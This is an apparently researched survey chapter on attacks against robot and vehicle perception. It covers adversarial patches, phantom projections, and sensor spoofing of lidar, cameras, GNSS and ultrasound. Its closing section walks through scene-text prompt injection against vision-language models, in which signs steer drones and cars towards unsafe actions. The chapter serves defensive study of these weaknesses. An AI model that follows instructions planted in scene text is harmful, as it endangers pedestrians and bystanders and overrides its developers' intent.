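Here $x$ is the image and $t$ is its correct label. The *perturbation* $\delta$ lists the number to add to each value in the image. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from $t$. Training reduces the loss, and the attacker tries to increase it. The *norm* $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured: $p=\infty$ gives the largest change to any single value, $p=2$ gives the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $p=0$ gives the number of values changed. Papers usually report the share of test images that the model gets wrong after each image's own $\delta^{*}$ is added to it.

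The norm-bounded problem replaces two parts of the first section's formula for the best attack. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ around one image replaces the action space $A$, and the model's loss replaces the attacker's purpose. The problem also leaves out the sensors $s$, the planner $g$ and the other data $h$.

The formulation became standard largely because it is easy to score. Testing a model on altered images requires a correct label for each one, and normally a person would have to look at the image to provide it. If the alteration is small enough, the original label still applies. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the error rate within a norm ball for this reason in 2014. Gilmer and colleagues, a group that includes Goodfellow, explain that the three meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had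 adopted similar rules.

A one-pixel shift shows how poorly these norms match what people notice. Suppose a photograph of railings has black bars and white gaps that are each one pixel wide, with black scored as 0 and white as 1. If the photograph moves one pixel sideways, a person will probably not see any difference. Yet nearly every value changes by 1, the largest change possible, so the shifted photograph is about as far from the original as an image can be. Few photographs are this extreme, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a one-pixel shift is a large perturbation for most images in any of these norms. The delivery robot's camera produces such shifts whenever the robot moves slightly. Two altered images can also be equally far from an original even though one looks almost unchanged and the other obviously spoiled.

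An attacker in the street has no reason to keep changes to the image within a fixed bound. They can cover half a sign with stickers or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues ignored this bound when they attacked a model that reads handwritten digits. Its designers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. The researchers altered the background as much as they liked but left the strokes of each digit alone, so that a person could still read it. The model got every image wrong. In a second attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

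The standard score can also overstate a model's robustness even to the perturbations it covers. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use an approximate search, and a weak search can miss perturbations that fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found to be less robust than their designers had reported.

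There is still a good case for the norm-bounded test. It gives a definite number that different groups can compare, and a model whose answer changes when nothing relevant has changed is not robust. Goodfellow co-wrote the critique but disagrees in it with his colleagues' emphasis on how many inputs a model gets wrong. He argues that security depends more on whether an error is easy to find, repeatable, and shared by several models. Small perturbations fit those criteria well, since a simple calculation finds one for most undefended models with very high probability. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may help security later.

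The argument that a model must at least pass this test depends on the attacker being able to deliver chosen pixel values to the model. Changes too small to see also preserve content, so a model that fails on them will fail against an attacker who can deliver those pixel values and may make any content-preserving change. Someone who submits the doorway photograph as a file can do this. Someone with a poster can't, because they control only the poster, and the camera may not record a faint pattern on it. For the delivery robot, the test is therefore directly relevant to the photograph but only weak evidence about attacks in the street.

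Defences that pass the test may also make a model less accurate on ordinary images. Many of those that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did so. In one comparison that they reproduce, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of exactly the assumed kind were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. A company that runs robots on pavements would have trouble justifying the assumption that attackers are that common, because most scenes there contain none.

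### What distance, light and printing do to an attack

An attack on an object has to withstand any distortion introduced between the object and the model. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured part of this distortion in *Accessorize to a Crime*. When they could alter every pixel of a face in an image file, they fooled a face-recognition model every time, with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would have overwhelmed changes that small.

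*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists several difficulties for an attacker who wants to alter a road sign. The distance and angle change continuously as a vehicle approaches, and the light varies. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, which looks different from every position. Printers can't reproduce every colour. A camera can't register a very faint pattern, which limits how inconspicuous the change can be. A vehicle will probably also combine its readings from several frames before acting, so a pattern that works in only one frame may have no effect.

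Attackers deal with this by looking for a pattern that works well on average over the views they expect:

$$\delta^{*} \in \arg\max_{\delta \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[L\big(f(\tau(\delta)),\, t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the object, and $\tau$ is one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a level of light. $\tau(\delta)$ is the image the camera would take of the altered object under those conditions. Researchers call the method *expectation over transformation*. The pattern it finds may not be the best one for any particular view, but the attacker no longer has to know which view the camera will get.

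The method helps only with conditions the attacker has thought of and can imitate. Athalye and colleagues simulated these conditions by computer when they used the method to make small 3D-printed objects. Eykholt and colleagues also used photographs of real signs, because they expected simulation to miss some physical effects.

An attacker tends to need a more visible pattern to fool a model in a wider range of conditions. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) describes two altered pictures of a cat that OpenAI had published. The one that fooled a model at several sizes had slightly blurred fur, which most people would miss. The one that also worked at several orientations had obviously been tampered with. An attacker may not need such a wide range against the delivery robot, which approaches a given crossing along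 the same pavement at walking pace. A designer therefore can't assume that a pattern that fails when seen from a passing car will also fail when seen from the pavement.

### Eyeglasses, stop signs and phantoms

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first real-world attack, in 2016. They printed altered images and photographed the prints. Many of the photos still fooled a classifier, but the team did not vary the camera's distance or angle. Later work gave the attacker less and less control over the conditions.

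Sharif and colleagues attacked face-recognition models with printed eyeglass frames that covered about 6.5 percent of the face image. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without exterior windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera with neutral expressions and moving their heads slightly. The researchers knew the internals of both models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When the aim was only to avoid recognition, each wearer succeeded in at least 80 percent of images, though one needed larger frames against the 10-person model.

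Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Each wearer tried to pass as two randomly chosen people. Four of the six attempts worked in 88 to 100 percent of images, and the other two in about 16 percent. When the researchers required a minimum confidence for a match, the success rates of those two fell to zero, and the rate for impersonating the actress Milla Jovovich fell from 88 to 48 percent. The frames cost about 22 cents to print. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif et al., 2019) reports later frames that are more robust and less conspicuous, and a method that scales better.

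Road signs are harder to attack because the camera moves. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to resemble street art. Their model sorted signs into 17 American types and was 91 percent accurate on its test images. It read the altered sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit in all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested. Some of these errors were by small margins, as in the image from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, where the model gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. They then drove towards the signs at up to 20 miles an hour with a smartphone camera on the car. The model read an unaltered sign correctly in every sampled frame, but read the altered one as the same speed limit in 84.8 percent of frames.

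The model saw only the sign, because the researchers had cropped each image by hand. A system on the road first needs a *detector* to find the sign in a wide scene. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published photographs and videos, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. The same group had already reported, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), that signs they designed and printed themselves did not fool YOLO in a simulation of a car driving past.

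Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why the attack fooled a classifier but not detectors. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the attack had been tested under less variation than it seemed. The classifier worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where a few stickers may matter more. Detectors don't place their boxes exactly around an object, so the pattern can appear in different positions within the box, and they also use the object's surroundings. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

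Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, soon produced such objects. They designed new posters and stickers for YOLO v2, with the sign's size, position and perspective added to the conditions that the pattern had to survive. The attack had to suppress every one of the many overlapping boxes in which the detector might report a stop sign. They then filmed the signs from up to 30 feet away and counted the frames in which the detector missed them:

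| Detector and alteration | Frames missed indoors | Frames missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, the same poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Both groups' results can be right because they tested different kinds of patterns. Lu and colleagues tested patterns made for a classifier, which did not work on detectors. Eykholt and colleagues made patterns for a detector, and one of them also worked on Faster R-CNN, a second detector they had not used in designing it. That pattern worked much less well outdoors, where Faster R-CNN still found the stop sign in about 60 percent of frames. The researchers left tests on moving vehicles to later work.

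*Phantom attacks* avoid most of these difficulties, because the attacker simply shows the camera a picture of the object they want it to detect. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla Model X braked. They also inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and the autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A second product, the Mobileye 630, issued false notifications in response to projected and displayed signs. The equipment cost a few hundred dollars, and the researchers needed no knowledge of the models.

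A phantom attack creates an input from scratch instead of perturbing an existing one, so no value of $\epsilon$ describes it. The input may not look suspicious, since drivers expect billboards to show pictures and may miss one that appears for an eighth of a second. Nassi and colleagues attribute the result to the detectors never having been trained to tell real objects from depicted ones. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which a flat image should not have fooled. The researchers suspect that the car braked anyway because its designers preferred caution when the sensors disagreed, but they inferred this from its behaviour.

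A later paper, *bAdvertisement* (2022), describes an attack that works without a projector or screen. It hides a road sign in a printed advertisement, such as one on the side of a bus, and a Mobileye 630 PRO read the hidden sign as legitimate. The attacker would alter the advertisement at the printing house and would never have to visit the road. The paper also shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light, with no attacker involved.

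### What has improved

Newer physical attacks are harder for people to notice, and some work against more than one kind of sensor. Gupta and Passerone describe road posters that make camera-based detectors report an object that is not there. Unlike earlier posters of this kind, these look natural on the tarmac. They work across several detectors and scenes, and their designers have tested them physically. Retroreflective patches are inconspicuous by day but cause misread signs at night, when a vehicle's headlights light them up. Another design hides pedestrians from both visible-light and infrared detectors, so an infrared camera added as a check on an ordinary one may fail along with it.

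Attackers can also change a scene without touching the object they want the model to get wrong. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack in which specially shaped objects placed nearby degrade detectors that build an overhead view of the scene from several cameras. The effect persists as the viewpoint changes, apparently because the detectors rely too heavily on context. Another group used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model classified it as an 80 km/h sign. With attacks like these, the person at the kerb who wants a collision would no longer need access to the approaching van.

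The evidence for vehicle camouflage is weaker. One study in the survey tested its pattern with a scale model and a modified driving simulator, which largely excluded the light, dirt and camera noise of a real street. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic art, pictures that look right only from a particular viewpoint, and reports a success rate above 90 percent across different weather, lighting and detectors, without access to the model. The 2018 stop-sign results are a reason for caution about any single figure, since the same poster's success rate ranged from 40 to 86 percent depending on the detector and whether it was indoors. *PHANTOM* also reports that deceiving one vehicle made the information shared between connected vehicles up to 89 percent more out of date, by one measure.

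*Ghost Attack* (2026) applies the phantom idea to face recognition, using a nineteenth-century optical illusion. An earlier method projected a pattern onto a person's face, which required that person's presence, access to the model and a separate calculation for each attack. The illusion needs none of these. *Ghost Attack* also concludes from the work on phantoms that, without suitable defences, higher-resolution sensors are more easily fooled by detailed fakes. If the delivery robot's company fitted sharper cameras to improve its doorway check, a thief's life-size picture of the right door might match the customer's photograph more closely, unless another part of the system confirmed that the doorway had depth.

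## How can an attacker deceive the sensor itself?

*Sensor spoofing* means feeding a sensor a false signal so that it reports something that is not in the scene. For example, if an attacker fires an infrared laser into the delivery robot's lidar, the lidar may report a wall across the street. A passer-by would see an ordinary street, though they could see stickers on a stop sign or a pedestrian projected onto the road. In the notation of the first section, nothing relevant has changed in the world $w$, and the error arises in $s$, as the sensor turns the world into data.

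An attacker who targets the sensor directly avoids some of the limits described so far. A disguise has to look like an ordinary face to get past a guard, whereas the guard can't see a pulse of infrared light at all. But the attacker usually needs special equipment and has to keep it pointed at the sensor.

Some attacks fall between the two kinds. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) lit traffic signs with LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras have a *rolling shutter*, which records the rows of an image one after another, so the flickering light on the sign produces stripes that appear only in the camera's image and can make a model misread the sign.

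### What the attacker can do, and from where

Attacks on a sensor can have four effects. *Blinding* leaves the sensor without a usable reading. *Biasing* shifts a reading, such as a distance or a position. *Adding* makes the sensor report something that is not there, which can lead to an *appearing attack*, where the system detects a false object. *Removing* takes away data about a real object, which can lead to a *hiding attack*, where the system misses that object.

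The three people who might interfere with the delivery robot want different effects. The prankster can stop it by blinding a sensor or making it detect an obstacle that isn't there. The thief would benefit from biasing the robot's estimate of its position, and the person who wants a collision needs to hide the approaching van from its sensors. Blinding a sensor might also cause a collision if the software treats missing data as an empty road.

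Attacks also differ in how much access to the sensor they require. Some use radio, which passes through many obstacles, so they work remotely without a line of sight. Others need a line of sight, and a few require the attacker to touch the sensor.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers and graded attacks by *precision* and *continuity*, among other criteria. Precision is low if the attacker can't control the error and high if they control it reliably. Continuity ranges from an error in a single frame to an error in every frame, and an attack that fails in more than a tenth of frames can't get the top grade. As with altered road signs, an error in a single frame may have no effect.

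### Lidar: false and missing echoes

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time $t$, the distance is

$$r = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo from a van 20 metres away takes about 133 billionths of a second. If a false pulse reaches the lidar 33 billionths of a second before that, the calculation gives 15 metres. As *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains, a basic lidar can't distinguish a genuine echo from any other light that arrives while it is listening.

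The lidar records each point in the direction it was aimed when the light arrived. To create a false car, an attacker therefore has to know where the lidar is aimed at each instant and time every pulse to match. The first attack, in 2015, avoided this by recording the lidar's own pulses and sending them back. The false points then always lay in the attacker's direction and could not appear nearer than the attacker, since relaying a pulse only adds delay. Later attackers synchronised their pulses with the scan and could place about 10 points at first and about 200 a few years later.

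Removing points requires a different method. Some lidars discard echoes that seem to come from very close to their own housing. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes placing false echoes in that zone, after which both the false and the real echoes were missing from the data. This method also depended on the lidar's schedule being predictable, and manufacturers often publish that schedule.

Newer lidars are less predictable. *Timing randomisation* varies when each pulse leaves, so an attacker who expects a fixed schedule gets the distances wrong. *Pulse fingerprinting* gives the outgoing light a changing pattern, such as a varying gap between two pulses, and rejects echoes that lack it. Manufacturers introduced both largely to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another.

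Almost all the early experiments used one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine, including several newer models. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points, enough to draw a recognisable car or person. But the VLP-16 was the only one on which an attacker could reliably produce a chosen pattern. Much of the earlier literature assumed that attackers could do this, without showing that it worked on other lidars.

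The researchers also found a removal attack that doesn't need the schedule. It floods the lidar with so many pulses that false returns crowd out the real echo whenever the lidar is receiving. It removed more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square. Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports that the team could conceal five existing cars. An older method dazzled the sensor with a continuous beam and hid a metal plate less than half a metre across for under four seconds. Sato and colleagues measured the lidars directly, but used a mathematical model of those measurements to assess three types of object detector. They did not test a complete driving system.

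Later papers seem to disagree about whether the newer features work, but they study different effects. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses false moving points to confuse a vehicle about its own position, calls randomised pulses an effective defence. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) says that no current feature of this kind is enough to prevent serious consequences such as a missed pedestrian. Randomisation makes it hard to put a false object in a chosen place, but an attacker who only wants to drown out a real one doesn't need to fire at a particular moment. For the delivery robot, hiding a real van is the more serious attack, yet the lidar's features hinder it less than they hinder a prankster trying to create a phantom wall.

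Automatic tracking has made it easier to aim at a moving lidar, although *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes lidar spoofing as hard to sustain against mobile platforms. On a private road, researchers kept a laser on the lidar of a car driven at 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. Their removal attack succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, and a version of it worked against pulse fingerprinting. A person was driving, so this tested only the lidar and its data. The same team also attacked a car controlled by self-driving software, but at no more than 15 km/h. A pavement robot moves at walking pace and often stands still at a kerb, which makes aiming much easier.

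False points are also hard to filter out of the finished point cloud, because they are statistically similar to real ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* therefore tries to recover the scene from the full record of returning light. The fingerprinting chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* picks new random parameters for each shot. Its threat model is an attacker who may know how the defence works and can choose the timing and strength of every pulse, but can't predict those parameters.

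A mirror can deceive a lidar without any electronics. The lidar's pulse bounces off the mirror, hits a real object somewhere else and returns the same way. The lidar calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla et al., 2025) introduced a low-cost attack of this kind. Every echo comes from the lidar's own laser, so defences based on randomisation and fingerprinting do not reject it.

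*MirrorGuard* (2026) looks for such phantoms by their brightness. In its recordings, they returned only 14% to 17% as much light as the real background at the same distance, and even the reflection of a white car returned only 13.5%. The paper also considers an attacker who knows the defence and picks a brighter object to reflect. The test still detected phantoms in all 18 simulated drives when their brightness was doubled. Against phantoms much brighter than that, the system has to work without the brightness test.

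### Cameras: light that changes between exposures

A camera adds up the light that reaches each pixel during an exposure. The simplest attack is to shine a strong light into the lens until the pixels can't register any more. This usually produces an obviously white image, which a designer can check for.

Cameras that combine exposures can fail less predictably. A long exposure shows detail on a dark pavement but turns headlights into white blotches, and a short one does the opposite. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, a method called temporal *high dynamic range*, or HDR. The merging software assumes the light stays the same from one exposure to the next.

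Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, deliberately broke this assumption with a pulsing light. The light that it adds to exposure $b$ is proportional to

$$q_b = E \int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt.$$

Here $E$ is the strength of the light at the camera, $W_b$ is the period during which exposure $b$ collects light, and $p(t)$ describes the pulses on a scale from 0 to 1. Exposures of different lengths overlap with the pulses by different amounts. One published sensor design combines exposures of 43 milliseconds and 0.043 milliseconds, so a pulse is far more likely to fall within the longer one. The software must merge these inconsistent images, and the result can be darker than it would be without the pulsed light.

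The researchers tested seven cameras indoors, in dim light, with the light source 2 metres away. They compared the attack with a steady light of matched brightness and with random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, median image brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under the steady light, 81.5 under random flashing and 9.0 under the attack. About a third of the frames under attack were at least 80 percent darker than under the steady light. The camera registered the scene as too dark and switched to its night mode or spotlight in all ten attack trials, but in none of the ten trials of each comparison. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames darkened by at least 80 percent. Images from other cameras mostly became brighter or lost contrast in part of the frame.

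The evidence that HDR is responsible is good but incomplete. The seventh camera, a Raspberry Pi model that did not merge exposures, still lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30 percent of frames, though it seldom lost as much as 80 percent. Pulsed light therefore also disturbs cameras without HDR, and merging exposures seems to explain only the deepest blackouts.

An eighth test came closer to a working vehicle by using a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot, in a parked car with the light 3 metres ahead. The screen normally showed the planned path in green, or a blocked path in red when an object stood in front, but under attack it showed neither. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames, while a road sign and a pedestrian became brighter. Domeke and colleagues observed the video and the screen, but not what the software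 had detected or planned.

Distance and daylight both weaken the attack. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 units at 2 metres to 12.6 at 8 metres. In a simulated daytime scene, the effect stayed below about 8 percent even at the closest range. The method therefore poses little threat to a car on a sunny road, but the delivery robot waiting at a kerb at dusk is in conditions much closer to those in which the attack worked.

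The researchers also propose a defence that drops an exposure if its brightness is too far from the value expected for the camera. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the altered exposure every time and reduced the median error in brightness from 60 to 13 percent. However, the researchers altered only the longest of three exposures in each scene. An attacker who altered two at once might leave the software without a reliable one.

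### Stereo depth: matching the wrong stripe

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without a lidar. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If $B$ is the distance between the cameras, $F$ is their focal length in pixels and $m$ is the shift in pixels, then the distance to the point is

$$z = \frac{F B}{m}.$$

If $F$ is 1,000 pixels and $B$ is 0.3 metres, a point 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If the point lies on a surface with stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, shifts of 24 and 36 pixels match almost as well, because they line each stripe up with its neighbour. A person would just see stripes, but the software could place the surface at 12.5 or 8.3 metres.

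*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness across several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of it closer than it was. The university says the error was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, but it is unclear whether the test car braked. The researchers ran tests in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. The announcement gives no distances or success rates, so it establishes that the weakness is widespread but not how reliably someone could exploit it.

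Stripes alone don't always change the measured distance. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern left it almost unchanged, at 7.1 metres instead of 7. The paper concludes that a small patch needs a more carefully structured design. The Florida team says a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it well. These findings are compatible because a repeated pattern makes a wrong match possible, but the software may still choose the right one.

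In physical tests, the correct depth can be hard to establish. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a small ground vehicle that approached two patches from 10 metres to 2 metres and recorded about 144 pairs of images in each test. The vehicle had no separate distance sensor, so the researchers also used stereo matching to estimate the correct depth. The test assessed the cameras' depth measurements and did not involve any driving decisions.

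An attacker can also create false matches with light. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that uses two lamps or projectors to cause glare in both images from a stereo camera. The software may match the glare from one lamp in the first image with the glare from the other lamp in the second, and so report an obstacle nearer or farther than either lamp.

Fences and railings can cause the same error, and Rampazzi stresses that the problem doesn't require an attacker. Her team's remedy for conventional algorithms is to recognise repeated patterns and keep the software from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the learned models. A designer could begin testing the delivery robot for this weakness at no cost, using the railings on its existing routes.

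### Positioning: signals that arrive at the wrong time

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time and data about its own orbit. For satellite $i$, at position $q_i$, the receiver measures

$$\rho_i = \lVert p - q_i \rVert + c\,b,$$

where $p$ is the receiver's position and $b$ is the error of its clock. There are four unknowns, three for the position and one for the clock, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

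The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. Jamming prevents the receiver from picking them up. Spoofing replaces them with false signals whose arrival times fit a different position. If an attacker delayed every signal equally, only the receiver's clock estimate would be wrong, but delaying them by different amounts changes $p$. A timing error of 100 billionths of a second in one signal changes the measured distance to its source by about 30 metres.

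Signed satellite messages, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, prevent an attacker from forging the contents. They give less protection against someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them slightly late, because the contents are still authentic and the receiver measures the delay itself. Lidar has the same problem with delayed light pulses.

Spoofing of this kind biases one value and leaves no trace in any camera image. The attacker must be within radio range of the robot but doesn't need to see it. The signal is hard to confine to one receiver, so it may also affect nearby phones and other robots. A sudden jump in position is easy to notice, but a gradual drift can look like ordinary error.

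How much this matters depends on the system's other inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-driving cars typically match satellite positions or camera images to a detailed map, because they need a position accurate enough to identify their lane. Smaller robots get their overall position from satellites or a simpler map and track short movements with wheel counters and motion sensors. A thief with a transmitter would control only one of the three inputs to the delivery robot's position estimate.

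### Radar and ultrasound

Radar measures distance by timing radio echoes and speed from the change in their frequency. An attacker can drown out the echoes or transmit false ones, much as with lidar.

Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound, which travels nearly a million times slower than light. An echo from 2 metres away takes about 12 milliseconds to return, so an attacker has plenty of time to respond with a false one. Sound fades quickly with distance, which is partly why acoustic sensing has a reputation for being safe. *From One Form of Energy to Another*, however, demonstrates an attack that uses light instead, as with the voice assistants described earlier. A laser creates vibrations through the photoacoustic effect, and these inject false signals into acoustic sensing.

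### Tape and scratches

An attacker who can touch a sensor doesn't have to aim or time anything. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a *perspective-shift attack* that a group from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker sticks a specific tape over the sensor, and the attack affects both lidars and cameras. Laskov gives no devices, distances or success rates in his short account and doesn't say whether the group tested a whole vehicle, so his warning that the attack may cause serious damage is a prediction.

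A film that bent all incoming light by only two degrees would make an object 20 metres away appear about 0.7 metres to one side of its true position. The delivery robot could then place a cyclist in the wrong lane or a doorway beside its actual location. The image would still look sharp and normal, so a check for blur or darkness would not detect the error.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack, in which scratches on a camera's lens alter the depth that a model estimates. This helps the attacker because a scratch looks like ordinary wear. The researchers contrast such attacks with altered scenes, in which the attacker controls what the camera sees at the moment of capture. An attacker who scratches the lens can be far away by the time the robot reaches a crossing.

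### Access, control and persistence

The ratings of control below are rough judgements drawn from the mechanisms and experiments above. The row for tape is the least certain.

| Channel and method | Access | Control over the error | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, added points | Line of sight | High on some older models, low with randomised timing | While the laser stays on target |
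| Lidar, removed points | Line of sight | Medium, since the attacker picks a direction but not single points | While the laser stays on target |
| Lidar, mirror | Placing an object in view | Limited by what the mirror can reflect | Until someone moves it |
| Camera, pulsed light | Line of sight, mostly within a few metres and in dim light | Low, since cameras respond differently | While the light is on |
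| Stereo, repeated pattern | A surface in view, or a projector aimed at one | Medium, since the software may still match correctly | Until someone removes the pattern |
| Satellite positioning | Radio range, without a view of the robot | Potentially high, but hard to confine to one receiver | While the transmission lasts |
| Radar | Radio range, usually near the beam | Varies with the design | While the transmission lasts |
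| Ultrasound | Close range, or line of sight with a laser | Varies with the design | While the signal lasts |
| Camera or lidar, tape | Contact | One fixed distortion | Until someone removes the tape |
| Camera, scratch | Contact | One fixed distortion | Until someone replaces the lens |

How long an attack lasts affects both what the attacker can achieve and what the operator can find. Tape stuck on a sensor in the morning distorts every crossing that day, whether or not a van is coming, and a worker who wipes the sensors before each journey would probably notice it. A laser would be more useful to an attacker who wants a collision, because they can switch it on for just the two seconds that matter. When the operator's staff examine the robot afterwards, the lidar will be clean and working.

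## What changes when the perception model can read and follow text?

The delivery robot reads notices with a vision-language model, so anyone with paper and a marker pen can add words to the data it acts on. They don't need a laser or a printed pattern that works from every angle. If the model treats the words as an instruction, the attack is a *scene-text injection*, a physical form of the *prompt injection* used against chatbots.

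### From labels to commands

A sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. The model that Eykholt and colleagues fooled with stickers had 17, so the stickers could at most make it choose the wrong one. Engineers decide in advance what a car does for each label.

A vision-language model can write any text at all. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe it as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(x),\, f_t(p)\big),$$

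where $x$ is the image and $p$ is the *prompt*, the written instruction from the system's developer or user. The vision encoder $f_v$ turns the image into a list of vectors, and $f_t$ turns the prompt into vectors of the same kind. The language model $f_l$ takes both lists and writes its answer piece by piece. By the time the words on a poster reach $f_l$, they are in much the same form as the developer's own words.

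The model may also receive markers that show where the image starts and ends. But it has learned what to do with them only from examples, and no separate mechanism stops words in the image from acting as an instruction. Developers can't simply keep the prompt and the image apart, because the model is useful only if it can combine them. A robot told to deliver to the door marked "Reception", for example, has to connect the word in its prompt with the word on the door.

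Earlier attackers had to make a model misread the scene. A model that follows text can read every word correctly and still do what the attacker wants, so testing how well it reads would not reveal the problem. Better reading may even help the attacker. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs carried over to new images better with the stronger of their two models, which they attribute to its better text recognition.

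Text can also mislead a model without giving it an instruction. A sign might falsely state that a road is closed to traffic, or put the wrong name on a door. Experiments on scene text often include such signs alongside ones that give instructions, such as telling a robot to cross. A defence that stops the robot from following instructions on signs may still let it rely on false information.

### Typographic attacks on CLIP

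The forerunner of these attacks dates from 2021 and involves CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a description $\ell_j$ of each candidate and picks the closest:

$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\max_j \cos\big(f_v(x),\, f_t(\ell_j)\big).$$

The cosine is largest when two vectors point the same way. A picture of a word and the word itself tend to produce similar vectors, so writing in an image can move the image's vector towards that of the wrong description. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, reports that when Goh and colleagues attached a handwritten label to an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever the label said. They described this as "reading first, looking later". Researchers call this kind of manipulation a *typographic attack*.

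The weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* reports that, on a benchmark of real photographs, such text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average. Other work traced the effect in CLIP to particular components in the later layers of its vision encoder, and found it in both small and large versions of the model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes that the weakness comes from large-scale training to align images with language, so a fix aimed at a few known attack phrases would not address the cause.

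Two early remedies work when the system only has to recognise objects. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found that CLIP could almost entirely avoid these errors if the candidate descriptions mentioned the writing, for instance by describing a stingray with the words "tape player" written on it. The vision encoder had therefore captured both the object and the writing, but the shorter descriptions had no room for both. A defender who uses this method has to anticipate the attacker's word or have another program read it first. *Dyslexify* (2025) instead suppresses the components that make the model sensitive to text, while it is running and without retraining, which would suit a robot that sorts fruit better than one that has to read street notices.

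### The CHAI experiments

Burbano and colleagues, at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, tested whether signs could redirect the decisions of drones and vehicles. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a vehicle's own hardware, in three tasks:

- In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded one.
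- In the tracking task, a system called CloudTrack searched for a police car from the air, and the attacker labelled a civilian car as one.
- In the driving task, a system called DriveLM answered a series of questions about six camera views and then chose an action. The attacker wanted an unsafe one, such as driving on while people were crossing.

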